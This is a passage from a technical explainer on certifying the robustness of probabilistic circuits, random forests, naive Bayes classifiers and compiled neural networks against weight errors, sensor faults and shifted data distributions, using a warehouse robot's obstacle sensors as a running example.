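| Share rejected | Robustness, total variation | Robustness, ε-contamination | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Probability of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.96 | 83.83 | 84.06 | 83.68 | 83.81 |
| 25% | 86.54 | 86.21 | 86.54 | 85.68 | 85.25 |
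| 75% | 89.77 | 89.73 | 88.72 | 89.87 | 84.21 |
| 90% | 90.52 | 90.23 | 87.82 | 91.73 | 81.44 |

Rejecting the predictions with the lowest class probability raised the forests' accuracy at first and then lowered it. The tenth of the predictions in which the forests had most confidence were right only 81% of the time (last column). Rejecting by robustness value kept improving accuracy throughout. Rejecting by disagreement between retrained forests gave even higher accuracy at the strictest level, but it required training ten more models. Test sets had at most 500 records, so no more than about 50 predictions per run remained at 90% rejection, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure. The differences were much smaller for naive Bayes classifiers, which they tested in the same way.

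The certificate for forests covers less than the one for credal SPNs because it varies only the weights at the splits. The distributions in the leaves stay fixed, including the class probabilities that decide each tree's vote. When every feature is known, an input has non-zero probability in only one leaf of each tree, because each leaf excludes values that belong on the other side of a split. Changing the split weights can then alter how much a tree counts, but not which class it votes for. The test therefore measures whether the forest's decision depends on how much each tree counts relative to the others.

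A rejected prediction could make the robot slow down or call a human operator. In *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018) instead pass the decision to the next circuit in a cascade when the robustness value of the first circuit's prediction falls below a threshold, such as 0.01. On 46 public datasets, these cascades were generally more accurate than a single circuit, especially with thresholds learned from the training data. Part of the gain may come from using a better model, since some of the first circuits were naive Bayes classifiers far weaker than the circuits that followed them. The experiments did not test whether deferring when a prediction had low probability would have worked equally well.

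### What the certificate leaves out

A decision that is more robust to errors in the weights can be less robust to errors in the input. In the table of four readings, the decision most robust to weight errors is to drive on when both sensors are silent, with a value of 0.28, but a single false camera alarm changes it to braking. The decision to brake when both sensors report has a lower value, 0.22, but does not change if either sensor is lost. If somebody jams both sensors in front of an obstacle, the robot will drive on, and that decision will have the strongest certificate of the four against weight errors, because the check takes the reading as given and varies only the weights.

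The certificate also takes the circuit's structure as given. The robot's circuit treats the two sensors as independent once the state of the aisle is known, so the probability that both miss an obstacle is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If fog causes most of the misses and affects both sensors together, the probability of a double miss could be as high as 0.3, even though each sensor's own error rate is exactly what the engineers measured. At ε = 0.1, the highest value in the credal SPN is 0.37 × 0.46 = 0.17. The true distribution would then lie outside the family, so the certificate would not apply to it. Widening the weight ranges until the probability of a double miss can reach 0.3 would help with this event, but every circuit in the family would still treat the sensors as independent in each branch.

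### A counterpart for deep networks

The definition of parameter robustness also applies to neural networks. For a ReLU network and a fixed input, bound propagation with uncertain weights takes a range for each weight and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the scores of the possible decisions. If the lowest score for "brake" exceeds the highest score for "drive on", no weight error within the given ranges can change the decision. The method is sound and takes one pass through the network.

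Propagating ranges through a neural network is generally not exact, for the same reason that shared sub-circuits cause false alarms. Suppose that weight errors let a hidden unit take any value h between 0.9 and 1.1, and that the scores are 2h for "brake" and 1.9h for "drive on". Braking always scores higher, but the separate ranges, 1.8 to 2.2 and 1.71 to 2.09, overlap, so the method returns "unknown". Computing a range for the difference, 0.1h, fixes this case, but the same loss of precision occurs between hidden layers, where nearly every unit feeds many others. Negative weights add to the problem, because lowering a hidden unit can raise one score through a negative weight and lower another through a positive one. In a circuit, lowering the value at any node can never raise the root, which is why the bounds on marginal probabilities are exact even with sharing.

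A second difficulty is choosing ranges that correspond to a real source of error. For errors caused by limited training data, a deterministic circuit offers a natural way to set the ranges, because a weight estimates the share of a node's examples that take a branch, and the number of examples at the node indicates how far off the estimate may be. A deep network has no equally direct way, since a single weight estimates no such share and quite different sets of weights can compute the same function. Retraining the network several times, as Detavernier and De Bock do with their forests, shows how much its predictions vary in practice, but tests only the weight settings that those runs produce. Rounding errors in stored weights have definite limits, so a certificate against them makes sense for either kind of model.

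## Exact robustness to changed inputs through compiled decision diagrams

To certify a decision against sensor faults, such as a jammed radar or a dirty lens, a verifier must find the nearby reading that most favours a rival class. If the robot chooses class c for the reading x, its decision withstands any k sensor faults exactly if

max P(c′, x′)/P(c, x′) < 1, over all rival classes c′ and all x′ that differ from x in at most k sensors.

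This maximum is hard to find even with exact marginals, because the hardness of MAP queries carries over. Suppose a circuit's readings follow some sum-product network S when the aisle is clear and a uniform distribution when there is an obstacle. The obstacle class then has the same joint probability for every reading, so some reading makes the robot drive on if and only if the highest value of S exceeds a threshold that depends on the root weights. Repeating the robustness test with different root weights would narrow down the highest value of S, so a fast test for all circuits would also answer MAP queries fast.

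### Naive Bayes: sorting is enough

A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent given the class. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, write its output as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of class c divided by the probability of the alternative:

log-odds(c | x) = log-odds(c) + w₁(x₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ), with wᵢ(xᵢ) = log [P(xᵢ | c)/P(xᵢ | not c)].

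Each term in the log-odds depends on one feature, so flipping that feature shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. Suppose the log-odds are 1.5, the decision changes below zero, and flipping the three features would lower the log-odds by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The largest drop alone leaves 0.3, and the two largest together leave −0.5, so an adversary needs two flips to change the decision. For any number of flips, the worst case consists of the largest drops, so sorting the drops is enough to find the fewest flips that change the decision.

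The robot's two-sensor circuit is a naive Bayes classifier. With an echo and an alarm, its log-odds are 2.64. Losing the echo lowers them by 2.23 and losing the alarm lowers them by 2.60, so the robot still brakes after either fault but not after both. If a robot with a hundred sensors had a circuit of the same form, a verifier could sort a hundred numbers instead of checking 19 trillion combinations of faults.

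The shortcut fails when features interact. If fog can blind both sensors together, a radar that detects nothing is weaker evidence of a clear aisle when the camera also detects nothing. The drop from losing the radar echo then depends on what the camera detects, so there is no fixed list of drops to sort.

### Finding the fewest flips in a decision diagram

A classifier with binary features and two classes is a function from bit strings to yes or no, whatever arithmetic it uses internally. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents this decision function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at one of two sinks, labelled with the decision, 0 or 1. Paths that lead to the same remaining function share the nodes that represent it, so the diagram can be far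 smaller than a table of all inputs.

Three sensors that decide by majority vote need four nodes:

| Node | Variable tested | Votes so far | Edge for 0 | Edge for 1 | Fewest flips from (1,1,1) | Fewest flips from (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | x₁ | 0 | A | B | 2 | 1 |
| A | x₂ | 0 | sink 0 | C | 1 | 0 |
| B | x₂ | 1 | C | sink 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | x₃ | 1 | sink 0 | sink 1 | 1 | 0 |

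The last two columns come from a recursion that Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) give in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* and take from *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). Let r be the fewest flips that lead from a node to the opposite decision. At the sink for the opposite decision r is 0, and at the sink for the current decision it is infinite. At every other node,

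r(node) = min{ r(child along the edge that agrees with x), 1 + r(child along the other edge) }.

For the input (1,1,1), the decision is 1 and the target is sink 0. At C, the actual value of x₃ leads to sink 1 and flipping it leads to sink 0, so r = 1. At B, flipping x₂ leads to C, so r = 2. At A, x₂ = 1 leads to C without a flip, so r = 1. From the root, reaching B takes no flips and reaching A takes one, so both routes need two flips in total. A single fault therefore cannot change the decision when the vote is unanimous, though it can when the vote is two to one.

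The computation visits each node once, so it takes time linear in the size of the diagram. In effect, it finds the shortest path to the other sink, where an edge has length 0 if it agrees with the reading and 1 if it does not. An engineer could also make the disagreeing edges shorter for a sensor that fails easily, or infinitely long for one that cannot fail. Shared sub-circuits caused false alarms in the check of weight errors, but shared nodes such as C do not cause them here, because a single path never tests the same variable twice and so the recursion cannot assign two values to one sensor.

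Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) generalise OBDDs. An OBDD node branches on one variable, whereas an SDD node can branch on a set of formulas over a group of variables, provided that exactly one formula holds for any input. Both kinds of diagram are decomposable and deterministic logical circuits. In an SDD for the opposite decision, the recursion takes the minimum at each "or" and adds the flips at each "and", because the parts joined by an "and" share no variables. For some functions, the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD.

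### Robustness of one decision and of a whole model

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) defines the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of feature flips that changes it, and the robustness of a model as the average of this number over all possible inputs. For the three-input majority vote, the decision has robustness 2 on the two unanimous inputs and 1 on the other six, so the model's robustness is 10/8 = 1.25.

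Without a diagram, both quantities are hard to compute. Checking whether a decision has robustness of at least k is coNP-complete. If k is larger than the number of features, this amounts to checking whether the function is constant, which for arbitrary formulas includes the problem of recognising those that are always true. Computing model robustness is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

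A diagram lets us answer the first question in linear time but does not make the second one easy. To compute model robustness, Shi and colleagues start with the set of all inputs that receive the decision 1. They keep only the inputs that would stay in the set no matter which single bit is flipped, and repeat this until the set is empty. For the majority vote, the set shrinks from four inputs to one and then to none. The sizes add up to 5, which is the total robustness of the four inputs, and the inputs with decision 0 contribute another 5. Each operation on the diagram takes polynomial time, but the diagrams can grow each round, so the whole procedure may take exponential time.

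### Compiling a Bayesian classifier

The recursion needs a diagram, and building one takes most of the computation. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm for naive Bayes starts from a decision tree that reads the features in a fixed order. After the first few features, the rest of the tree represents another naive Bayes classifier, with the same weights for the unread features but a new starting log-odds. Two branches at the same depth therefore differ only in their starting log-odds. If the difference is too small to change any later decision, the algorithm merges them.

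In the robot's case, an echo brings the log-odds to 0.85. A camera alarm raises them to 2.64 and a silent camera lowers them to 0.04, so the robot brakes either way and the diagram needs no camera node on the echo branch. Without an echo, the log-odds are −1.39, and the camera reading determines whether the robot brakes. The finished diagram has two nodes and computes "echo or alarm".

To determine when it can merge nodes, the algorithm works upwards from the sinks and computes the interval of starting values that would leave each node's decisions unchanged. The interval at the root certifies robustness to one kind of weight error. For the robot, this interval runs from −0.44 to 1.79, so all four decisions stay the same while the prior probability of an obstacle lies between 0.391 and 0.857. Below the lower end, the robot would no longer brake on an echo alone.

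Merging limits the growth of the diagram. With n binary features, at most 2ᵏ branches reach depth k, and at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different classifiers can remain. This second limit holds because raising the starting value changes the remaining classifier only when one of its 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs crosses the threshold. The smaller of the two limits peaks near the middle, so the diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes instead of 2ⁿ. Chan and Darwiche used a good feature order and obtained diagrams of about 50,000 nodes for random classifiers with 30 features and about a billion possible inputs. A classifier for a public mushroom dataset, with 22 features and 10¹⁴ possible inputs, needed 43,638 nodes. Building a diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds.

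The exponential bound is unlikely to disappear, because *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into such a diagram is NP-hard. The paper also extended the algorithm to classifiers with a tree of hidden variables between the class and the features, where the bound rises to 2^(3n/4), or from about a million to about a billion at n = 40. Tractable inference does not guarantee a compact decision function. A naive Bayes model is among the simplest probabilistic circuits, and its marginals take linear time, but its decision function may have no small diagram.

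For a naive Bayes classifier, sorting is enough to find the robustness of one decision, but a diagram helps with questions about all inputs at once. Counting the readings for which the robot brakes takes time linear in the diagram's size. Checking whether the classifier is monotone, meaning here that an extra echo or alarm can never turn "brake" into "drive on", takes quadratic time.

### Compiling a neural network

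Shi and colleagues apply the same method to neural networks with binary inputs and step activations, in which a neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. That sum has the same form as the log-odds of a naive Bayes classifier, so Chan and Darwiche's algorithm also compiles neurons. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 exactly if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

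Either A or B is enough to reach the threshold if C is 0, but both are needed if C is 1. The neuron is therefore a majority vote among A, B and "not C", and its diagram is the one in the table above with the edges for the third variable swapped.

Connecting the neurons' diagrams in the same way the network connects the neurons produces a logical circuit for the whole network. This circuit is generally not decomposable, since one input can reach the output through many neurons. The compiler therefore builds an SDD for each gate in turn, from the inputs upwards. When compilation fails, it is usually at this step, because combining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, and the SDDs can grow exponentially over a long series of combinations.

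In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to tell a 1 from a 2 in black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 16 by 16 pixels each. They gave the networks the same architecture but different random starting weights, and compiled both exactly.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Edges in the SDD | 3,653 | 440 |
| Model robustness (flips) | 11.77 | 3.62 |
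| Highest robustness of any input | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks differ by little more than one percentage point in accuracy but by a factor of three in model robustness. Model robustness is an average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise. On real test images the ratio falls to 1.7. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, consider the average over all inputs to have little practical meaning and average over a sample of images instead. Even for the more robust network, changing a handful of well-chosen pixels would alter the classification of some test images.

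The diagrams also show which pixels are enough to determine a decision. Shi and colleagues compiled another network, which told 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy, into an SDD with 28,735 edges. For one image of a 0, three white pixels guaranteed the answer, whatever the values of the other 253. This is an extremely strong robustness certificate, but it is also a defect, because the network still answered 0 when the researchers filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1. A robot with the same defect would ignore real obstacles and still have a perfect certificate, because input robustness requires only that the decision stay constant and does not account for cases where it should change.

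### How far compilation scales

A network with 256 inputs compiled to a decision diagram with a few thousand edges because none of its neurons has more than nine inputs. The first layer's filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, the second layer's filter covers 2 × 2 values, and the output neuron receives a 3 × 3 grid. A single neuron connected to all 256 pixels is much harder to compile, with a worst-case bound of 2¹²⁸ nodes.

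Rounding the weights helps with such neurons. If the weights are integers, and the absolute values of the weights and threshold sum to W, the diagram of a neuron with n inputs has on the order of nW nodes. For single neurons that distinguished 0 from 1, Shi and colleagues found that weights with two digits of precision gave 98.6% accuracy and weights with one digit gave 97.8%. With five digits, all ten attempts to compile ran out of memory. The certificate applies to the rounded neuron, so engineers would have to deploy that neuron in place of the original.

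Tang and colleagues reduced the size of the diagrams with a different method, which works best for neurons whose weighted sum is always far from the threshold. On ten networks for 16-by-16 digits, measuring robustness on a sample of images took between 53 minutes and two hours per network, 15 to 31% less than with Chan and Darwiche's diagrams. The method examines all 2ⁿ input combinations for a neuron with n inputs, so it too is practical only for neurons with few inputs.

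Binarized networks also restrict the weights to +1 and −1. A neuron then outputs 1 if at least k of its n inputs have the right value, and its diagram needs only about k(n − k) nodes. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds a compiler on this fact and tests it on networks that recognise all ten digits, with a limit of eight hours. The compiler can compile the decision function for every input, or only for images within a few flips of a given one. The table shows selected results, and the times in the six-flip rows are averages over ten images.

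| Input pixels | Neurons in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Inputs covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25% | All | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27% | All | 3 hours, 153 million nodes |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | All | Unfinished after 8 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | Within 6 flips | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 75% | Within 6 flips | Out of memory for all ten images |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88% | Within 6 flips | 4 minutes |

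Covering all inputs was feasible only for networks too inaccurate to be useful. Restricting the region helped a great deal, even though more than 300 trillion images lie within six flips of a 784-pixel image. The network with 784 inputs was easier to compile than the one with 100, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most. For eight of the ten test images, they proved that no combination of up to six flips changes the correct decision of the 784-input network in the table. A single flip changed the decision on one of the other two images, and the network had misclassified the other before any flips.

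The compiled diagram also gives the exact number of nearby images that the network misclassifies. Zhang and colleagues compared these counts with estimates from NPAQ, a tool meant to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. NPAQ did so in 89 of 115 cases (77%) and took 5 to 1,340 times as long as the exact method.

### What the guarantee attaches to

None of these certificates uses the probabilities in the original model. The recursion is exact whether the diagram was compiled from a Bayesian network or a neural network. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the decision function is small enough to compile, which may be true for a small neural network but not for a large probabilistic circuit. The exponential computation moves from each query to the compilation, which happens once, before deployment.

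This trade-off can suit a controller. The robot makes several decisions a second, and with a diagram of a few thousand edges it could compute the robustness of each one, slowing down whenever a single sensor fault would change the command. If the engineers need to check only a few decisions, compilation is the wrong choice. Shi and colleagues point out that a solver for logical formulas can check one decision directly and scales to larger networks, while compilation is worthwhile for computing counts and averages.

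### Continuous sensor readings

A decision diagram captures a classifier exactly only if the classifier's inputs and outputs are discrete, as Darwiche notes. These methods therefore suit black-and-white pixels better than most signals in a control system, such as a radar's distance reading in metres. Random forests meet the condition even with continuous features, because each split compares a reading with a fixed threshold and the decision depends only on the results of those comparisons.

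Other controllers need rounded inputs, and the number of flipped bits is then a poor measure of distance. If eight bits encode the radar reading, flipping the last bit changes it by 1/256 of the range, while flipping the first changes it by half. It is better to use a diagram whose nodes have one edge for each interval of readings, such as each metre. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm allows features with more than two values, and the recursion still works if each edge's weight is the distance from the actual reading to the nearest point of that edge's interval.

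Suppose the robot has two range sensors and brakes if either shows an obstacle closer than 2 metres. With readings of 1.9 and 1.2 metres, the robot drives on only if errors raise the first reading by at least 0.1 metres and the second by at least 0.8, so it still brakes under any errors that add up to less than 0.9 metres. Replacing the sum with a maximum in the recursion gives the limit for the largest single error, which is 0.8 metres.

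Finer intervals make the diagram larger. For a naive Bayes controller with ten sensors and b intervals per sensor, the bound on its size is on the order of b⁵ nodes. This is about 33,000 nodes for eight intervals and about a trillion for 256. Coarse intervals keep the diagram small but discard information the controller may need, such as whether an obstacle is 1.1 or 1.9 metres away.

Rounding also produces a different controller. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a network with rounded weights and activations may not keep the properties of the original, so a proof about one does not transfer to the other. The loss of accuracy can be small, as when Tang and colleagues replaced the smooth activations of a trained digit-recognition network with steps and its accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%. But a network that loses little accuracy on average may still decide differently at a critical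 reading, so the robot must run exactly the version that the engineers compiled.

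## Training and bounding circuits for a shifted data distribution

A new warehouse may have more obstacles and more dust on the camera lens. The robot still receives the same kinds of readings, but how often they occur and what they indicate about the aisle both change. A certificate that covers only the readings close to a particular one does not account for this change, so the engineers need distributional robustness, a bound that holds for every nearby data distribution.

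### How trained circuits fail on unfamiliar data

Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* that circuits can cope poorly with unfamiliar data even though their inference is exact, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. They trained a circuit to read house numbers in street photographs and had it reject any image for which the predicted class probabilities were too evenly spread. With the threshold set to accept 95% of house-number images, the circuit rejected only 24% of images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes.

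A circuit can give a class a high conditional probability even when the image itself has a tiny probability. Suppose the circuit gives an unfamiliar image a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ with one class and 10⁻⁴³ with each of nine others. The conditional probability of the first class is then about 99%. The calculation is exact, but conditioning discards the tiny probability of the image, which might have served as a warning.

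Ventola and colleagues propose a remedy adapted from a neural-network technique that deletes random connections, repeats the prediction many times and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. In a circuit, one upward pass can compute the mean and variance of each node's value under such deletions without sampling, although shared sub-circuits complicate the formulas. Over all rejection thresholds, this improved the circuit's precision in detecting LSUN images by a factor of 2.7. The method gives a better warning signal but does not bound how badly the circuit can perform.

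Deliberate corruption does more damage. Ciotinga and colleagues trained a circuit in the usual way on NLTCS, a health survey with 16 yes/no variables per record, and measured its average log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to a test record. The average was −6.09 on unchanged records, or a typical probability of about 1 in 440. It fell to −11.26, or 1 in 78,000, after an adversary flipped one well-chosen bit in each record, and to −23.02, or 1 in 10 billion, after five flips. A circuit that gave all 2¹⁶ possible records the same probability would score −11.09 on any test set, so one flip per record was enough to make the trained circuit score slightly worse than a uniform distribution.

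### Training against corrupted records

If ordinary training leaves a circuit this fragile, one response is to train it on the worst data it might meet. Peddi, Rahman and Gogate (2022), in *Robust learning of tractable probabilistic models*, set this up as a game. The learner chooses the weights θ to make the records probable, and an adversary, who may flip up to h bits in each record, tries to make them improbable:

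max over θ of Σₓ min { log P_θ(x′) : x′ differs from x in at most h bits }.

The number h limits the Hamming distance between a record and its corrupted version, which is the number of positions where they differ. As with sensor faults, exact inference evaluates only one corrupted record at a time, and a record with a thousand binary variables has about 8 trillion versions that differ from it in at most five positions. Peddi and colleagues therefore construct the sets of possible corruptions by a more efficient method and adjust the weights with a gradient-based local search. Such a search can stop at weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best possible, so training does not prove that the circuit meets a stated bound.

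*Learning Distributionally Robust Tractable Probabilistic Models in Continuous Domains* (Dong, Amato and colleagues, 2024) deals with continuous variables, such as a distance in metres, for which flipping bits makes no sense. It shows that a learner can solve the adversarial training problem efficiently if the model gives exact log-likelihoods and trains efficiently on weighted data. A deep generative model that can only estimate its log-likelihood does not meet the first condition. On several real datasets, the robust models had much higher log-likelihoods than ordinary ones on adversarial test sets, and sometimes also did better on the original data.

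### The Circuit-Wasserstein distance

Both methods need training data, and an engineer may have only the finished circuit. Hardening it without data requires a way to measure how far another distribution lies from the one the circuit represents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a poor choice for this, because it becomes infinite as soon as one distribution allows a record that the other rules out. The Wasserstein distance does not have this problem. It is the lowest average cost of turning records from P into records from Q:

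W(P, Q) = min E_γ[d(x, y)],

where γ ranges over the joint distributions of x and y that have P and Q as their marginals. Such a joint distribution is called a coupling, and it describes which records turn into which. If d is the Hamming distance, W is the smallest average number of bits that somebody must flip per record. An adversary with a budget of h bits per record can therefore move a dataset by at most h.

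Computing W is #P-hard even when P is a distribution of K independent fair coin flips and Q has only two possible outcomes, as Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard*. When W is defined with squared distances, a corner of the K-dimensional cube is nearer to the first outcome than to the second exactly when a weighted sum of its bits lies below a threshold. Counting these corners amounts to counting the sets of items that fit into a knapsack, which is #P-complete. W is smallest when Q gives the first outcome a probability equal to the share of corners nearer to it, so a fast method for computing W would also find that share. Approximating W to very high precision is also #P-hard. For lower precision, Taşkesen and colleagues give an algorithm that works when Q has two outcomes, with a running time that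 grows with the precision required.

Both distributions in this proof are tiny circuits, and they split their variables in the same way. Matching structure therefore does not make the ordinary Wasserstein distance easy. Ciotinga and Choi (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits*, change the question instead. Their Circuit-Wasserstein distance, CW, allows only couplings that are themselves circuits and that pair the nodes of P with the corresponding nodes of Q. Such couplings exist for compatible circuits, and the best one follows from an upward pass with three rules:

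- For two leaves over the same variable, CW is the ordinary distance between two single-variable distributions. For yes/no variables with probabilities p and q, this is |p − q|.
- For two product nodes, CW is the sum of the distances between matching children, because the children have separate variables and the Hamming distance adds up over variables.
- For two sum nodes with weights θᵢ and φⱼ, CW is the minimum of Σ wᵢⱼ CW(nᵢ, mⱼ) over non-negative pair weights wᵢⱼ whose rows add up to θᵢ and whose columns add up to φⱼ.

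The last rule is a small linear program. It gives the true minimum because the weights inside the children do not depend on the weights of their parent, and reducing a child's distance can never increase the total, so the algorithm can compute the children's distances first and treat them as constants. Its running time is quadratic in the size of the circuits if sum nodes have a bounded number of children. Unlike the algorithms for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it does not need the circuits to be deterministic.

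Suppose that in the new warehouse obstacles appear with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the radar detects them with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7. The recursion compares each branch of the old circuit with each branch of the new one.

| Old branch | New branch | Obstacle bit | Radar | Camera | Distance | Best pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacle | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
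| Obstacle | Clear | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Clear | Obstacle | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Clear | Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The result is CW = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.26 flipped bits per record. The ordinary Wasserstein distance, which is easy to calculate with only eight possible records, is 0.20. The difference comes from the radar bit. The share of records with an echo falls from 40% to 35%, so an unrestricted coupling needs to change the radar bit in only 5% of records. The coupling circuit has to match each pair of branches separately, so it removes echoes from 8% of records and adds them to another 3%.

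CW is never smaller than W, since it takes the minimum over fewer couplings, but the gap depends on the circuits. On randomly generated pairs small enough for an exact calculation, Ciotinga and Choi found an average correlation of 0.90 between the two distances. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a popular approximation that they applied to samples from the circuits, had an average correlation of 0.29. The method also scales well, taking less than five seconds to compare two circuits for handwritten digits with over 11,000 edges each.

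### Hardening a finished circuit

PeTeR, the method that Ciotinga and colleagues built on this distance, starts from a trained circuit P̂ and looks for weights θ that do well on the worst distribution nearby:

max over θ, min over φ of E[log P_θ(x)] for x drawn from Q_φ, subject to CW(P̂, Q_φ) ≤ ε.

The adversary Q_φ is also a circuit. Both Q_φ and the model P_θ begin as copies of P̂ and keep its structure, so all three are compatible as long as P̂ is structured-decomposable. The algorithm alternates between updating θ and φ. It first draws samples from Q_φ and adjusts θ to make them more probable under P_θ. It then takes several steps that adjust φ to make P_θ do worse, with a penalty λ × CW(P̂, Q_φ) for moving Q_φ away from P̂. The factor λ rises when this distance exceeds ε and falls when it is below ε. The algorithm computes the gradient of CW from the dual solutions of the linear programs,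 which give the change in distance for a small change in a weight.

The table gives the average log-likelihoods on NLTCS. The budget is the number of bits flipped per record in both the corrupted test sets and robust training.

| Training | Budget | Unchanged records | Adversarial flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | −6.09 | −11.26 | −8.41 |
| Peddi and colleagues | 1 | −9.36 | −10.91 | −10.13 |
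| PeTeR | 1 | −6.79 | −9.31 | −8.04 |
| Ordinary | 3 | −6.09 | −18.43 | −11.46 |
| Peddi and colleagues | 3 | −10.34 | −11.14 | −11.22 |
| PeTeR | 3 | −7.79 | −11.56 | −9.79 |
| Ordinary | 5 | −6.09 | −23.02 | −13.24 |
| Peddi and colleagues | 5 | −10.86 | −10.61 | −11.44 |
| PeTeR | 5 | −9.90 | −11.75 | −10.76 |

At a budget of one, PeTeR halves the typical probability of a clean record and makes an attacked record about seven times as probable, which seems worthwhile. At a budget of five, clean records become 45 times less probable. The score under attack improves from −23.02 to −11.75, but this is still below the −11.09 of a circuit that treats all records as equally likely. At this budget the adversary can change almost a third of a record, which leaves little worth modelling. The same budget does less harm when records are longer. On the DNA dataset, which has 180 variables, PeTeR at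 a budget of five scores −84.23 on clean data (against −79.97 for ordinary training) and −96.08 under attack (against −117.82). A circuit that treats all records as equally likely would score −124.8.

PeTeR did better than the method of Peddi and colleagues on unchanged data in 19 of the 21 combinations of dataset and budget. Under attack, it did better in six of seven cases at a budget of one, but in only ten of 21 overall. Ciotinga and colleagues attribute the losses at larger budgets to the looseness of CW as an upper bound on Wasserstein distance. Every distribution within a CW distance of ε is also within a Wasserstein distance of ε, but the reverse is false. In the robot's case, training with ε = 0.2 would leave out the new warehouse, whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 0.20 but whose CW distance is 0.26. The worst distribution tends to lie at the edge of the Wasserstein ball, where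 the smaller CW ball omits some distributions.

The attack in these experiments is also weaker than the word "adversarial" suggests, because Ciotinga and colleagues chose the flips greedily to hurt the ordinary circuit and then applied the same corrupted records to the hardened ones. On NLTCS at a budget of five, the circuit of Peddi and colleagues scores slightly higher on these records than on unchanged ones. Flips aimed at each hardened circuit would be a fairer test. Log-likelihood also does not measure decisions. A circuit can be right to give a corrupted record a low probability, and the experiments do not report how often a classifier or controller built on these circuits would choose wrongly.

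### Why the hardened circuit has no certificate

Ciotinga and colleagues present PeTeR as a way to give a trained circuit guarantees within a Wasserstein ball. However, the algorithm's steps do not provide the provable lower bound that a certificate would need, one that holds for the circuit's average log-likelihood under every distribution in the ball.

| Step | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original circuit | CW recursion | Exact for CW, upper bound on W |
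| Update of the hardened circuit | Average of log P_θ over samples from Q_φ | Sampled |
| Update of the adversary | Logarithm of the average of P_θ under Q_φ | Exact value of an upper bound |
| Search for the worst distribution | Gradient steps | May miss the worst case |

Sampling is necessary because the average of log P_θ under another circuit is #P-hard to compute without determinism. With compatible and deterministic circuits, both updates could use exact gradients. For the adversary, the algorithm uses Jensen's inequality, E[log P_θ] ≤ log E[P_θ], whose right-hand side is easy to compute for compatible circuits. But this is an upper bound, and a certificate needs a lower bound. A low right-hand side proves that the adversary has found a bad distribution, but a high value does not rule one out.

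The bound can also be very loose. Suppose half of the adversary's records have probability 0.5 under the hardened circuit and the other half have probability 0.01. The true average log-probability is −2.65, and the bound is −1.37. If the probability of the second half drops to 10⁻¹⁰, the true average falls to −11.86, but the bound falls only to −1.39. An adversary guided by the bound therefore gains almost nothing by finding the records on which the circuit fails most badly. PeTeR is best seen as a training method that improves results on the corruptions tested so far, and engineers would have to obtain any guarantee separately.

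### Proving bounds for a changed environment

Guaranteed bounds exist for a different version of the problem, in which engineers specify which parts of the environment may change. In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network, which has a table of each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. They add the decision as a variable that a fixed rule determines from the sensor readings. A compiler turns the network and the rule into a single circuit, in which the probability of a mistake is an ordinary marginal.

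A change in the environment replaces some of the tables. In the most general case, it also gives a variable new causes, as when drivers begin to take a safety course because an insurer rewards it. The goal is to find the highest probability of a mistake over all allowed changes. Wang and colleagues show that computing it is about as hard as a MAP query in a Bayesian network, so they instead compute an upper bound in one upward pass through the circuit. Wherever the circuit branches on a variable whose table may change, the algorithm takes the larger of the children's values instead of their weighted sum, as if an adversary chose the branch. The circuit has to branch on the causes of such a variable before the variable itself.

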